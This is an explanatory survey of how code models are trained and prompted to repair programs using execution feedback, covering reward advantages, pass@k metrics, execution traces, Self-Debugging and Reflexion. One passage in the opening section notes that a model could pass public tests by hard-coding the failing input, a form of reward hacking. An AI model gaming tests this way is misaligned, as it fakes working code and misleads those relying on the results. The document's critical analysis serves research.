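# Training code models on multi-turn interpreter and error feedback

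## What is a feedback loop for code, and how is it scored?

In a feedback loop for code, a language model writes a program, a computer compiles or runs it, and the output is added to the model's prompt before the model writes again. Researchers also use the loop to train the model to succeed more often on later attempts. A rising score may come simply from having another attempt, so it does not by itself show that the model acts on the output.

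A small case contains all the parts. Someone asks for a Python function that returns True if any two numbers in a list lie closer together than a given limit. The task and the mistake follow an example that Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, adapted from a standard benchmark. The model's first attempt is this:

```python
def has_close(values, limit):
    for left, right in zip(values, values[1:]):
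        if abs(left - right) < limit:
            return True
    return False
```

The function compares only neighbours. With a limit of 0.5 it gives the right answer for [1, 1.2, 3], where the close pair happens to be adjacent. For [1, 5, 1.2] it returns False, because the 5 stands between the two close numbers. The test program then produces a message, worded here much as Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, worded theirs:

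```
Input [1, 5, 1.2], 0.5 failed:
Expected output True but got False
Give it another try.
```

The message joins the original request and the failed program in the prompt, and the model writes a second attempt:

```python
def has_close(values, limit):
    values = sorted(values)
    for left, right in zip(values, values[1:]):
        if abs(left - right) < limit:
            return True
    return False
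```

Sorting puts the nearest numbers side by side, so comparing neighbours is now enough.

The message is *execution feedback*, which is text that comes from compiling or running a program. Other examples are compiler errors and traces of a program's steps. A *turn*, or attempt, is one complete program and the feedback on it. A *rollout* is the full episode from the problem statement to the last attempt, and this one has two turns. The second program is a *repair*, which is a correct program written with the failed one and its feedback in the prompt.

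The test on [1, 5, 1.2] is a *public test*, meaning the model sees its result between attempts. The model never sees the *hidden tests*, which are used to score its final program. Gehring and colleagues end a rollout when a program passes every public test or the model runs out of attempts, usually three, and only then run the hidden tests. Because the public feedback contains the expected answer, a second attempt could pass the public tests by merely checking for the list [1, 5, 1.2] and returning True, and without hidden tests, training would reward it. Hidden tests can also be too weak to catch wrong programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) put the rate of false positives, wrong programs that pass every test, at 30 to 60% in earlier datasets of competition problems. Extra generated tests helped reduce it to 4% in their dataset, CodeContests.

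The repaired function alone doesn't show whether the feedback helped. The model may have added the sorting because of the failing test, or it may write a correct version in a third of its fresh attempts anyway. To find out, researchers compare the loop with *blind resampling*, which means asking again with only the original prompt. They can also send *placebo feedback*, a message such as "Give it another try" that contains no information about the fault.

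### What training changes

A language model writes a program one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far, so the same prompt can yield different programs. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. On the second turn of the example, the situation is the request, the faulty function and the message.

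*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the policy to imitate an example program by raising the probability of each token given the ones before it. Training on the repair above would make the sorting line more likely after that prompt. Reinforcement learning instead uses programs the model has written. Each program gets a *reward*, such as 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the update makes high-reward programs more likely and low-reward ones less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) similarly describes fine-tuning as working token by token towards a specific text, and reinforcement learning as working on whole responses and also showing the model what to avoid.

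The raw reward is a poor guide because a pass on an easy problem provides little information. The update therefore uses the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline, roughly the expected reward. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, a pass has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure has an advantage of −0.9. If it solves a problem one time in ten, a pass has an advantage of 0.9.

The two algorithms that recur in this field get their baselines differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, normally learns its baseline by training a value function alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come from the current situation. PPO also limits each update. Once an action's probability has changed by a set fraction (20% in the paper's best-scoring setting), moving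 it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

For language models, the value function is typically a second network about as large as the policy, which takes extra memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid this. GRPO drops the value function and samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. To get each output's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts on a problem pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on training models to write unit tests, gives the formula without the division, which would make the advantages 0.75 and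 −0.25.

When every sample in a GRPO group passes, or every sample fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. A feedback loop can help on hard problems, since a later turn may produce the one success the group needs. *LEAP* (2026), which trained models to write code for graphics processors, sorted multi-turn GRPO rollouts into immediate passes, passes after debugging, and failures. On the easier problems, most of the learning signal came from immediate passes and rather little from passes after debugging, so training in a loop can largely teach a model to write a better first program.

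Standard GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the example, the faulty first function would get as much credit as the second. Deciding how much of the final reward each attempt should receive is called *credit assignment*.

### Counting solved problems

The basic score is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a model solves with a single program. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k the usual measure with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The paper's 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, solved 28.8% of them with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

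To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n programs for each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. With five programs, two of them correct, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is 0.9. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses this method with five samples, so its pass@5 for a problem is 1 if any of the five programs is correct and 0 otherwise.

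Pass@k is a lenient metric because it runs every program on the hidden tests. Programming contests penalize wrong submissions, and a user usually wants one program. Li and colleagues therefore defined *n@k*. The system generates k programs, chooses n of them without access to the hidden tests, and solves the problem if any of the n passes. Pass@k is the special case in which n equals k, so it is an upper bound on n@k.

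Gehring and colleagues applied n@k to feedback loops by counting every turn as a sample. Their 1@3 means one rollout of up to three programs, with one final program submitted, so a budget of 100 samples allows 33 such rollouts. This allows *equal budget* comparisons, in which each method may generate the same number of programs. The count is still rough, because a loop that succeeds on its first turn leaves part of its budget unused, and a repair needs a longer prompt than a fresh attempt. The budget can also be measured in tokens, which includes explanations of errors as well as programs.

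### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts. Three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one succeeds 65.7% of the time. A feedback loop that raises the success rate from 30% after one attempt to 60% after three therefore does worse than resampling without feedback. Each repair in that loop succeeded only about 24% of the time, compared with 30% for a fresh attempt. One possible cause is *anchoring*, a model's tendency to write nearly the same program again when its failed program is in the prompt.

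This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that every task has the same success rate, and that the tests are good enough to pick out the right program among the three. Tries are independent in blind resampling because no attempt has an earlier one in its prompt. But success rates vary widely between tasks. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 36%, and if all three problems shared that rate, three tries would solve 74% of them. Calculated separately for each problem, the chances after three tries are 99.9%, 43% and 1.5%, an average of only 48%.

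On real software the gap is wider. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled repeatedly from the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real code repositories. One sample solved 15.9% of the issues and 250 samples solved 56%. If every issue had been equally hard, five samples would have been enough to solve 56%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chance of every attempt failing on any single problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but a small fraction of problems with tiny success rates makes the average improve more slowly.

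Therefore, 65.7% is a ceiling for three blind tries. If a model always solved 30% of the tasks and never solved the rest, three blind tries would still give 30%, and a loop at 60% would be far better. The only way to tell which case holds is to run blind resampling on the same problems and compare the results. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) is built around that comparison.

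Unequal difficulty also makes repair rates easy to misread. As Meir and colleagues stress, a problem the model has just failed is more likely to be a hard one. If the model fails its first attempt at one of the three HumanEval problems, chosen at random, a fresh second attempt has about a 12% chance of success, down from 36% for the first. A repair rate of 20% looks poor against the original 36%, but it is higher than blind resampling would achieve on the same failures.

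### From a score to a text

Early work turned test results into a numerical score. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a 770-million-parameter model on programming problems and scored each program it wrote: −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1.0 if it passed them all. They then subtracted the score of a baseline program, which the model produced by always choosing its most probable token. If the baseline program did not compile, a sampled program that ran but failed a test ended up with +0.7, so training made it more likely even though it was wrong. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the outcome and weighted the tokens based on its predictions.

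The model trained on these scores did not have the error text in its prompt. CodeRL also had a separate repair model, whose input was the problem, the failed program, the class of outcome and a subtype such as a syntax error or an index out of range. This input still left out the full output, with its failing input and expected value. Later systems put this text in the prompt. Olausson and colleagues only prompted existing models with it, while Gehring and colleagues also trained on it, so that the same rollout supplied both a message for the next attempt and a reward for the update.

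## How much does an error message, a failing test or a trace tell the model?

After a failure, the text added to the prompt can range from a statement that the code failed to a record of every line that ran. The model has to find the fault itself if the message is short, and more detail helps only if the model can use it.

The faulty `has_close` function from the previous section shows how much feedback can vary in detail. A bare verdict, such as "a hidden test failed", shows only that some input breaks the function. A compiler error usually includes a line number, but compilers report only violations of the language's rules, such as a missing bracket or a mismatched type, and `has_close` contains none. A crash is often easier to trace to its cause. If the function had read past the end of the list, Python would have stopped at that line and printed a traceback, which lists the calls that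 led there.

But `has_close` runs to the end and returns the wrong answer, so the test's assertion fails. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) explains why the faults behind such failures are harder to locate than those behind crashes. For a fault to show, the faulty line must run and corrupt the program's data, and the corrupted data must reach the output. A crash usually happens soon after the corruption, but an assertion fails only once the wrong value has reached the output. Its traceback points to the line in the test, wherever the fault is. The model therefore gets a failing input and a message like "Expected output True but got False", but not the location of the fault.

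A trace fills in the steps between input and output. Here is the failing run written as comments beside the code, roughly in Adnan and Kuhn's format:

```python
def has_close(values, limit):  # values = [1, 5, 1.2], limit = 0.5
    for left, right in zip(values, values[1:]):  # (1, 5), (5, 1.2)
        if abs(left - right) < limit:  # False, False
            return True  # never reached
    return False  # returned False
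```

The model still has to notice that the pair 1 and 1.2 is missing.

### The argument in bits

Adnan and Kuhn put these differences into numbers. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so 5 bits are enough to find one faulty line among 32. They write L for the unknown faulty line, o for the feedback and H for uncertainty in bits. The information in the feedback is the amount by which it reduces the uncertainty:

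I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

The trace, the output and the verdict form a chain. The trace ends with the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected one gives the verdict. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality, so:

I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. The output can carry more, but it doesn't always add to the verdict. For example, if a function can return only True or False, the expected value is True, and the test fails without a crash, then the function must have returned False. The trace usually carries more information than the output because many different runs end in the same value.

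In practice a verdict seldom provides its full bit. Suppose that 1,000 possible edits are equally likely to be the right one, so that finding it takes about 10 bits. If the model tries one of them, the test passes one time in 1,000, and the expected information is:

0.001 × log₂(1000) + 0.999 × log₂(1000/999) ≈ 0.011 bits

A failure is by far the more likely result, and it rules out one candidate, which provides only about 0.0014 bits. Ten verdicts would be enough to find the right one if each halved the candidates, but trying edits one at a time doesn't do that. A model that receives only verdicts depends mostly on its own estimate of which edits are plausible.

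### Available and usable information

The inequality compares the messages on their own, but in a repair loop the prompt also contains the program and often the failing input. When it contains both and the program is deterministic, a reader with unlimited time could work out the trace and would learn nothing new from seeing it. The reader could not work out the expected output this way, because it comes from the test and not from the program.

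A trace saves a language model from having to simulate the program. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that a model which simulates each step correctly 98% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of getting 50 steps in a row right. With a trace, the model can look up each value and judge whether it makes sense.

GPT-4, a model from 2023, struggled to simulate programs. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, asked it to write out the exact trace of a program. It succeeded for 50% of the correct programs from a set of student exercises, 26% of the faulty ones, and 15% of a more varied set of 300 programs. Formatting slips also counted as failures, but real traces clearly contained details that GPT-4 could not reliably supply itself.

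A model may still fail to benefit from those details. *Usable information* is the part of a message that a reader with limited computing power can extract. Adding text to a message never reduces its total information, but it can reduce the usable part, such as when a long trace distracts the model from the one line that matters. The chain of inequalities therefore gives an upper limit on what a trace can contribute, and experiments have to measure how much a particular model gets out of it.

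### Breakpoint Debugging

Adnan and Kuhn's own experiment used a method they call Breakpoint Debugging. When an assertion fails on a visible input, the method returns the failed program with its runtime values in comments, as in the example above. Otherwise it sends an ordinary error message. Breakpoint Debugging changes only the prompt, whereas *NExT* (2024) trains models on traces in a similar format.

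The experiments used four open Qwen2.5 Instruct models from 2024, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The problems came from HumanEval, BigCodeBench (1,140 Python tasks with varied function calls) and LiveCodeBench (175 competition problems). Each model first made one attempt at each problem, then up to five repairs based on ordinary error messages. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and 100% on HumanEval.

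The models then started again on the tasks that had ended in an assertion failure. In one condition, they had a new first attempt and up to five repairs with traces. In the other, they had six fresh attempts without feedback (blind resampling), so both conditions allowed the same number of programs. The table shows the total number of tasks solved across the four models.

| Benchmark | Leftover tasks | Six fresh attempts | Repairs with one trace | Repairs with traces of all failing public tests |
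|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, the loop with one trace solved 29.5% of the leftover tasks, compared with 22.4% for fresh attempts. These figures are comparable because both count tasks solved by any of six generations, which in the loop are a new first attempt and five repairs. The paper's abstract instead gives 26.7% for traces, a figure the paper never defines. That would be about 271 tasks, which matches no row of the results. The abstract also mentions a budget of five generations, but the 22.4% it gives for fresh attempts comes from six.

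About a third of those successes came from the new first attempt, which solved 9.5% of the tasks before the model received any feedback. Repairs with traces then added 20 percentage points, while five more fresh attempts added about 13.

This is evidence that traces beat blind resampling on BigCodeBench, but not that they beat ordinary error messages. The plain loop scores zero on these tasks only because the set consists of the tasks it failed, and Adnan and Kuhn did not run it on them a second time. A second run would have solved some of them by luck, probably about 9.5% on the first attempt alone. Adnan and Kuhn also ran each configuration only once. Over the whole of BigCodeBench, accuracy is modestly higher with traces (78.4%) than with fresh attempts (76.8%).

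The advantage of traces over fresh attempts grew with model size, mainly because fresh attempts succeeded less often. Fresh attempts solved 26% of the tasks the 7B model had failed but only 16% of those the 72B model had failed, while attempts with traces solved 29% and 27%. Larger models fail fewer tasks, so the ones they fail are harder. Adnan and Kuhn also suggest that a capable model, asked again without feedback, tends to write the same wrong program.

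Traces also reduced anchoring. On BigCodeBench, 28% of repairs in the plain loop were identical to the previous program, compared with 8% with one trace. On HumanEval the share fell from 23% to 6%. The share of attempts that passed more tests than the previous attempt also rose, from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval. Selection may explain part of the change, because the plain-loop figures come only from runs that never succeeded, and a run that keeps repeating the same program is likely to fail.

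The models solved fewer tasks on all three benchmarks when shown traces of every failing public test than when shown a single trace, possibly because the extra text made the useful part harder to find. On BigCodeBench, showing every trace used 28% more tokens than the plain loop. Showing a single trace used 3.9% fewer tokens than the plain loop, because it reduced the number of calls by 16% while making each call about 15% longer.

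### Why traces did not help on LiveCodeBench

Fresh attempts solved 29 of the LiveCodeBench tasks and traces solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.31). Hidden tests partly explain why traces gave no gain. In 27.8% of the leftover tasks, the plain loop's program had already passed every public test, so the only feedback left was that a hidden test had failed. Without that test's input, there was nothing to trace.

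Yet traces made little difference even where they were available. Adnan and Kuhn also scored the programs on the public tests alone. The plain loop passed these tests on 27.8% of the tasks, and the loop with one trace passed them on 28.5%. The new first attempt alone accounted for about half of that 28.5%. The 7B and 32B models did better with a trace, but the 14B and 72B models did worse.

Adnan and Kuhn's explanation is that models mostly fail competition problems because they choose the wrong algorithm or misread a constraint. The trace then shows a program that correctly implements a mistaken plan, so no single value looks out of place. If the model makes a slip, such as writing a wrong condition, some value in the trace conflicts with the evident purpose of the code. `has_close` falls in between because every comparison in its trace is correct, but a necessary comparison is missing.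 The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Adnan and Kuhn did not label the causes of the failures.

### Other experiments with traces

LDB, an earlier system introduced in *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), had seemed to show a clearer benefit. It divides each program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. It records the variables' values after each block and asks the model to judge the blocks one by one before rewriting the program. With up to ten rounds of debugging, GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval rose from 73.8% to 82.9%. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder solved only one more problem, which raised its score from 39.0% to 39.6%.

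Most of GPT-3.5's gain did not depend on real runtime values. When the model had to imagine the program's execution, it reached 80.5%, solving about four fewer of the 164 problems than it did with real values. Real values seemed to matter more in later rounds. Repeated sampling nearly stopped improving after two or three rounds, while LDB continued to gain. Recording values after every line instead of every block did not help, and the score was again 80.5%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a single line means too little for the model to judge it. PyCapsule, an earlier system by Adnan and Kuhn's group that returns only a tidied error message, reported 85.2% with the same model, though the two systems did not run under the same conditions.

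Haque and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs from three collections of bugs, with either a failing test alone or a failing test and a trace. Adding the trace clearly helped in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's fixes that were correct rose from 49.3% to 51.1% on Java programs with planted bugs, but fell from 79.1% to 73.7% on student programs.

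The length of the traces seems to be part of the problem. In two of the collections, failed fixes tended to have longer traces, although harder programs may also produce longer traces. Haque and colleagues therefore had a long-context version of GPT-4 condense each trace before the repair, which raised GPT-4's score on the Java bugs from 51.1% with the full trace to 57.2%. The condensed trace cannot contain more information about the run than the original, so the gain must come from easier reading or from reasoning that the condensing model added. On the student programs, however, the condensed trace still did worse than the failing test alone.

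The strongest result in favour of traces comes from TraceRepair, a more elaborate system that combines them with a debate between several repair strategies (*From Guessing to Seeing*, 2026). Using DeepSeek-V3.2, it correctly fixed 392 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, more than any other system in the comparison. But the benchmark setting gave the location of each fault, so the traces cannot have helped to find it, and the total does not separate the effect of the traces from that of the debate. With GPT-3.5, TraceRepair fixed 224 bugs, fewer than the 241 fixed by a rival that looks up relevant fix patterns.

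### Comparing kinds of feedback

Tests of traces leave out most of what a model might receive. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, compared six kinds of feedback on 572 faulty Python programs. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, one chance to repair each program. These are the average success rates in the version from February 2026:

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
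|---|---|
| Failing test, static analysis, fixed notice and expert advice together | 63.6% |
| Expert advice, from a model that has the correct program | 62.9% |
| Failing test | 57.9% |
| Fixed notice: "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Static analysis | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model without the correct program | 48.8% |

The fixed notice, a form of placebo feedback, is the most useful baseline here. Models given only this notice repaired more than half of the programs with no information about the fault. The content of a failing test added about 5 percentage points, which may be a slight overestimate because the same tests also scored the repairs. Expert advice added another 5 points, but it was based on the correct program, which an ordinary repair loop doesn't have.

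Two kinds of feedback did worse than the placebo. The first, which Dai and colleagues call compiler feedback, comes from static analysers such as pylint, which inspect Python code without running it and also comment on style. In one of their examples, a call had too many arguments, but the analyser flagged unused arguments instead, and the model's repair left the faulty call in place. The second, advice from a model that had not seen the solution, could mislead in the same way. A message that directs the model to the wrong place can therefore be worse than no information.

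*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study's first version, which had 394 tasks, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Failing tests again came first and the fixed notice second, with rates of 60.4% and 57.5% for GPT-4o and 66.6% and 62.5% for Claude. For GPT-4o, the lead of failing tests over the notice came entirely from CoderEval, a set of tasks from real projects, where the rates were 42.1% and 35.7%. On the simpler HumanEval, the notice did marginally better.

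The ranking did not hold in Java. Lalonde and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini insert a logical fault in each of 50 programs and then repair them. It repaired 43 with the fixed notice and 41 with a failing test, a difference that is not statistically significant. This may be because the tests checked only whether a condition was true, so their failure messages had no expected and actual values to show and gave little information beyond the failure itself. For 50 further faults that stopped the programs from compiling, the model repaired 47 with real compiler errors and 46 with the notice. Most were syntax errors, which it could evidently find by reading the code. The experiment used few programs, and the same model inserted and repaired the faults, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

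How much a model gains from test output also depends heavily on the model. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on BigCodeBench. The feedback could include compiler output, test output and written advice from GPT-4o, which played either a novice who mostly restated the other feedback or an expert who had the correct program. Each figure is the share of problems solved within ten rounds, and the last three columns also include compiler feedback.

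| Model | First attempt | Compiler only | All test results | Tests and novice advice | Tests and expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.4% | 45.4% | 64.8% | 70.8% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 41.6% | 41.6% | 46.1% | 56.6% | 85.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.8% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 55.2% |

Compiler feedback alone had almost no effect on any of the models. CodeLlama-7B's first programs all compiled, for example, so there were no errors to report. The same kind of test output raised GPT-4's score by 24.5 points and CodeLlama-7B's by 1.2. There was no control in which the models tried again without feedback, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's gain came from the extra attempts.

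The novice advice added little to what was already in the test output, yet it raised DeepSeek-Coder-33B's score by a further 10.5 points and GPT-4's by only 2. The weaker model apparently needed the output put into words, although GPT-4o may also have added some diagnosis to the advice. More feedback could also lower scores. Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the problems with compiler feedback and expert advice, 61.8% when Han and colleagues added the results of some tests, and 57.1% when they added the results of all of them.

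## How does self-debugging by prompting work?

Self-debugging by prompting uses a prompt to have a model examine its program before writing another, without changing the model's weights. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested their version, Self-Debugging, on Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder. Newer models now outperform all four, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

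### The steps of Self-Debugging

The method uses *few-shot prompting*, in which the prompt opens with a few worked examples for the model to imitate. Each example shows a task, a first program, feedback on it and, if the program was wrong, a corrected one. The new task follows in the same layout. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on any available tests. The model may then explain the program or trace its execution in words. A feedback message indicates whether the program is right, and if it is wrong, the model writes a new one. The loop ends when the feedback is positive or after ten debugging turns.

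The feedback comes in four formats, shown here for the faulty `has_close` function:

| Format | What the prompt gains |
|---|---|
| Simple | "The code above is wrong. Please fix it." |
| Unit test | The failing call, the value it returned (False) and the value the test expected (True) |
| Explanation | The model's description of each line, such as "this loop pairs each number with the next one" |
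| Trace | The model's account of the run, such as "left is 1 and right is 5, so the difference is 4" |

When tests are available, the explanation or trace accompanies the test result. The model writes the trace itself, so the trace can contain mistakes, unlike the recorded values in the previous section.

The explanation imitates *rubber duck debugging*, in which a programmer finds a mistake by explaining code line by line to a rubber duck. But an explanation can also justify a mistake. In one worked example in the prompt, a function counts the ways to cover a board three squares high with dominoes. It returns 1 for a board one square wide, although dominoes cannot cover exactly three squares. According to the explanation beside it, the board cannot be filled, so there is one way to fill it, by placing no dominoes.

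### Gains with unit tests

Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks with tests. TransCoder has 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, each with ten tests, all included in the prompt. MBPP has 500 short Python tasks, each with one public test and two hidden ones. A program that passes the public test may still be wrong, so when one does, the prompts for chat models ask whether the code is correct. The system keeps a revised version only if it also passes the public test.

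These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Model | First program | Simple | Unit test | Test and explanation | Test and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| TransCoder | StarCoder | 70.0 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
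| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| MBPP | StarCoder | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

The simple notice gives the model no details about the error, though the system still ran the tests to decide when to send it. The notice alone produced about three quarters of Codex's best gain on each benchmark and of GPT-4's best gain on MBPP. On TransCoder, GPT-4 gained 3.6 points with the notice and 11.5 with the test results. Explanations changed the score by at most 2 points when the model already had the test results, and traces lowered it in several cases.

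In one TransCoder problem, the C++ function subtracts the character '0' from a digit to get its numerical value, and the model copied the subtraction into Python, which doesn't allow it. The simple notice did not lead to a correct program. The test result included Python's error message about subtracting one string from another, and the model then converted both characters to numbers before subtracting. More than 30% of the successful repairs on TransCoder dealt with such differences between the two languages.

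Asking for an explanation may help newer models more. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to two repairs on each HumanEval problem. Its score rose by 11.0 points when it was prompted to explain the bug before fixing it, by 12.2 when prompted to reason step by step, and by 6.7 when prompted only for a fix. Explaining first helped Llama 3.1 8B solve only about one more problem. Some of the difference between prompts for the 70B model could be noise, because its scores before any repair ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across runs.

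### Gains without unit tests

Spider, the third benchmark in the 2023 experiments, requires SQL database queries and has no unit tests. The system can run a query and show the model the resulting table, but the model has to determine whether that table answers the question. The model first works out how many columns the answer should have, then describes what the query does, and finally compares that description with the question.

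A worked example in the prompt is based on the question of which customers have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query joins the two conditions with OR, and its description shows that it returns customers with either status. The second uses AND and returns an empty table, because a single order cannot have two statuses. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps those who appear in both lists.

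With explanations, Codex's accuracy on Spider rose from 81.3% to 84.1% overall, and by 9 points on the hardest questions. The simple format, in which Codex judged its query without explaining it, gave no gain. The other three models improved by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the TransCoder and MBPP experiments without running any tests. On MBPP, traces were the best feedback format for both GPT-4, which rose from 72.8% to 76.4%, and Codex, which rose from 61.4% to 66.2%. On TransCoder, Codex gained 3.5 points, GPT-4 gained 1.1 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. Without tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident about their first programs. Codex, by contrast, fell to 57.6% on MBPP with simple feedback, so it must have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones.

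### Reflexion

In Self-Debugging, the model explains what the program does. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model instead writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. For `has_close`, it might write, "I compared only neighbours, so I missed close pairs with another number between them. I should sort the list first."

Reflexion has three roles, which the same language model can fill with different prompts. An actor writes the program, an evaluator judges it, and a self-reflection model writes a lesson from any failure. The system stores the lesson in a memory and adds it to the actor's next prompt, along with the previous program and its test results. For programming tasks, the memory holds only the latest lesson on the current problem. Shinn and colleagues call this process verbal reinforcement, although it doesn't change the model's weights.

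Reflexion's evaluator for code runs up to six tests written by the model. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised the score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, and on 40 hard LeetCode problems from 7.5% to 15.0%, a gain of three problems. On MBPP in Python, it lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The loop stopped too early when wrong programs passed the model's own tests. These made up 16% of the passing programs on MBPP, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

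Shinn and colleagues removed the written lesson and the tests one at a time to separate their effects, using 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 30 with a single program and 34 with full Reflexion. With tests but no lesson, it again solved 30. With lessons but no tests, it solved 26, because it had no signal to stop and broke programs that already worked. The lesson seems to have mattered, but the evidence is a difference of only four problems. Reflexion also required a capable model. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it.

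### Returns from further attempts

Chen and colleagues allowed ten debugging turns, but most successful runs ended within three. On TransCoder, Codex gained around 12 points from the first turn, nearly all of its total gain.

Newer models show the same pattern. Arimbur tested seven, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to four repairs on HumanEval and MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Later rounds had fewer failures left to fix, but the success rate on those failures also fell. For the seven models combined on HumanEval, the first repair fixed 34% of the failed programs, the second fixed 14% of those that remained, the third 12% and the fourth 3.5%.

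Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, extended the range to ten repairs. They ran four published tools and a plain chat loop with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o-mini, on tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating code. The table gives the average increase in completed tasks at each repair, relative to the step before:

| Tool and task | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
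|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
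| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs produce most of the achievable gain. The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. They ran most configurations only once and used low-cost models, so the small differences in the later columns mean little.

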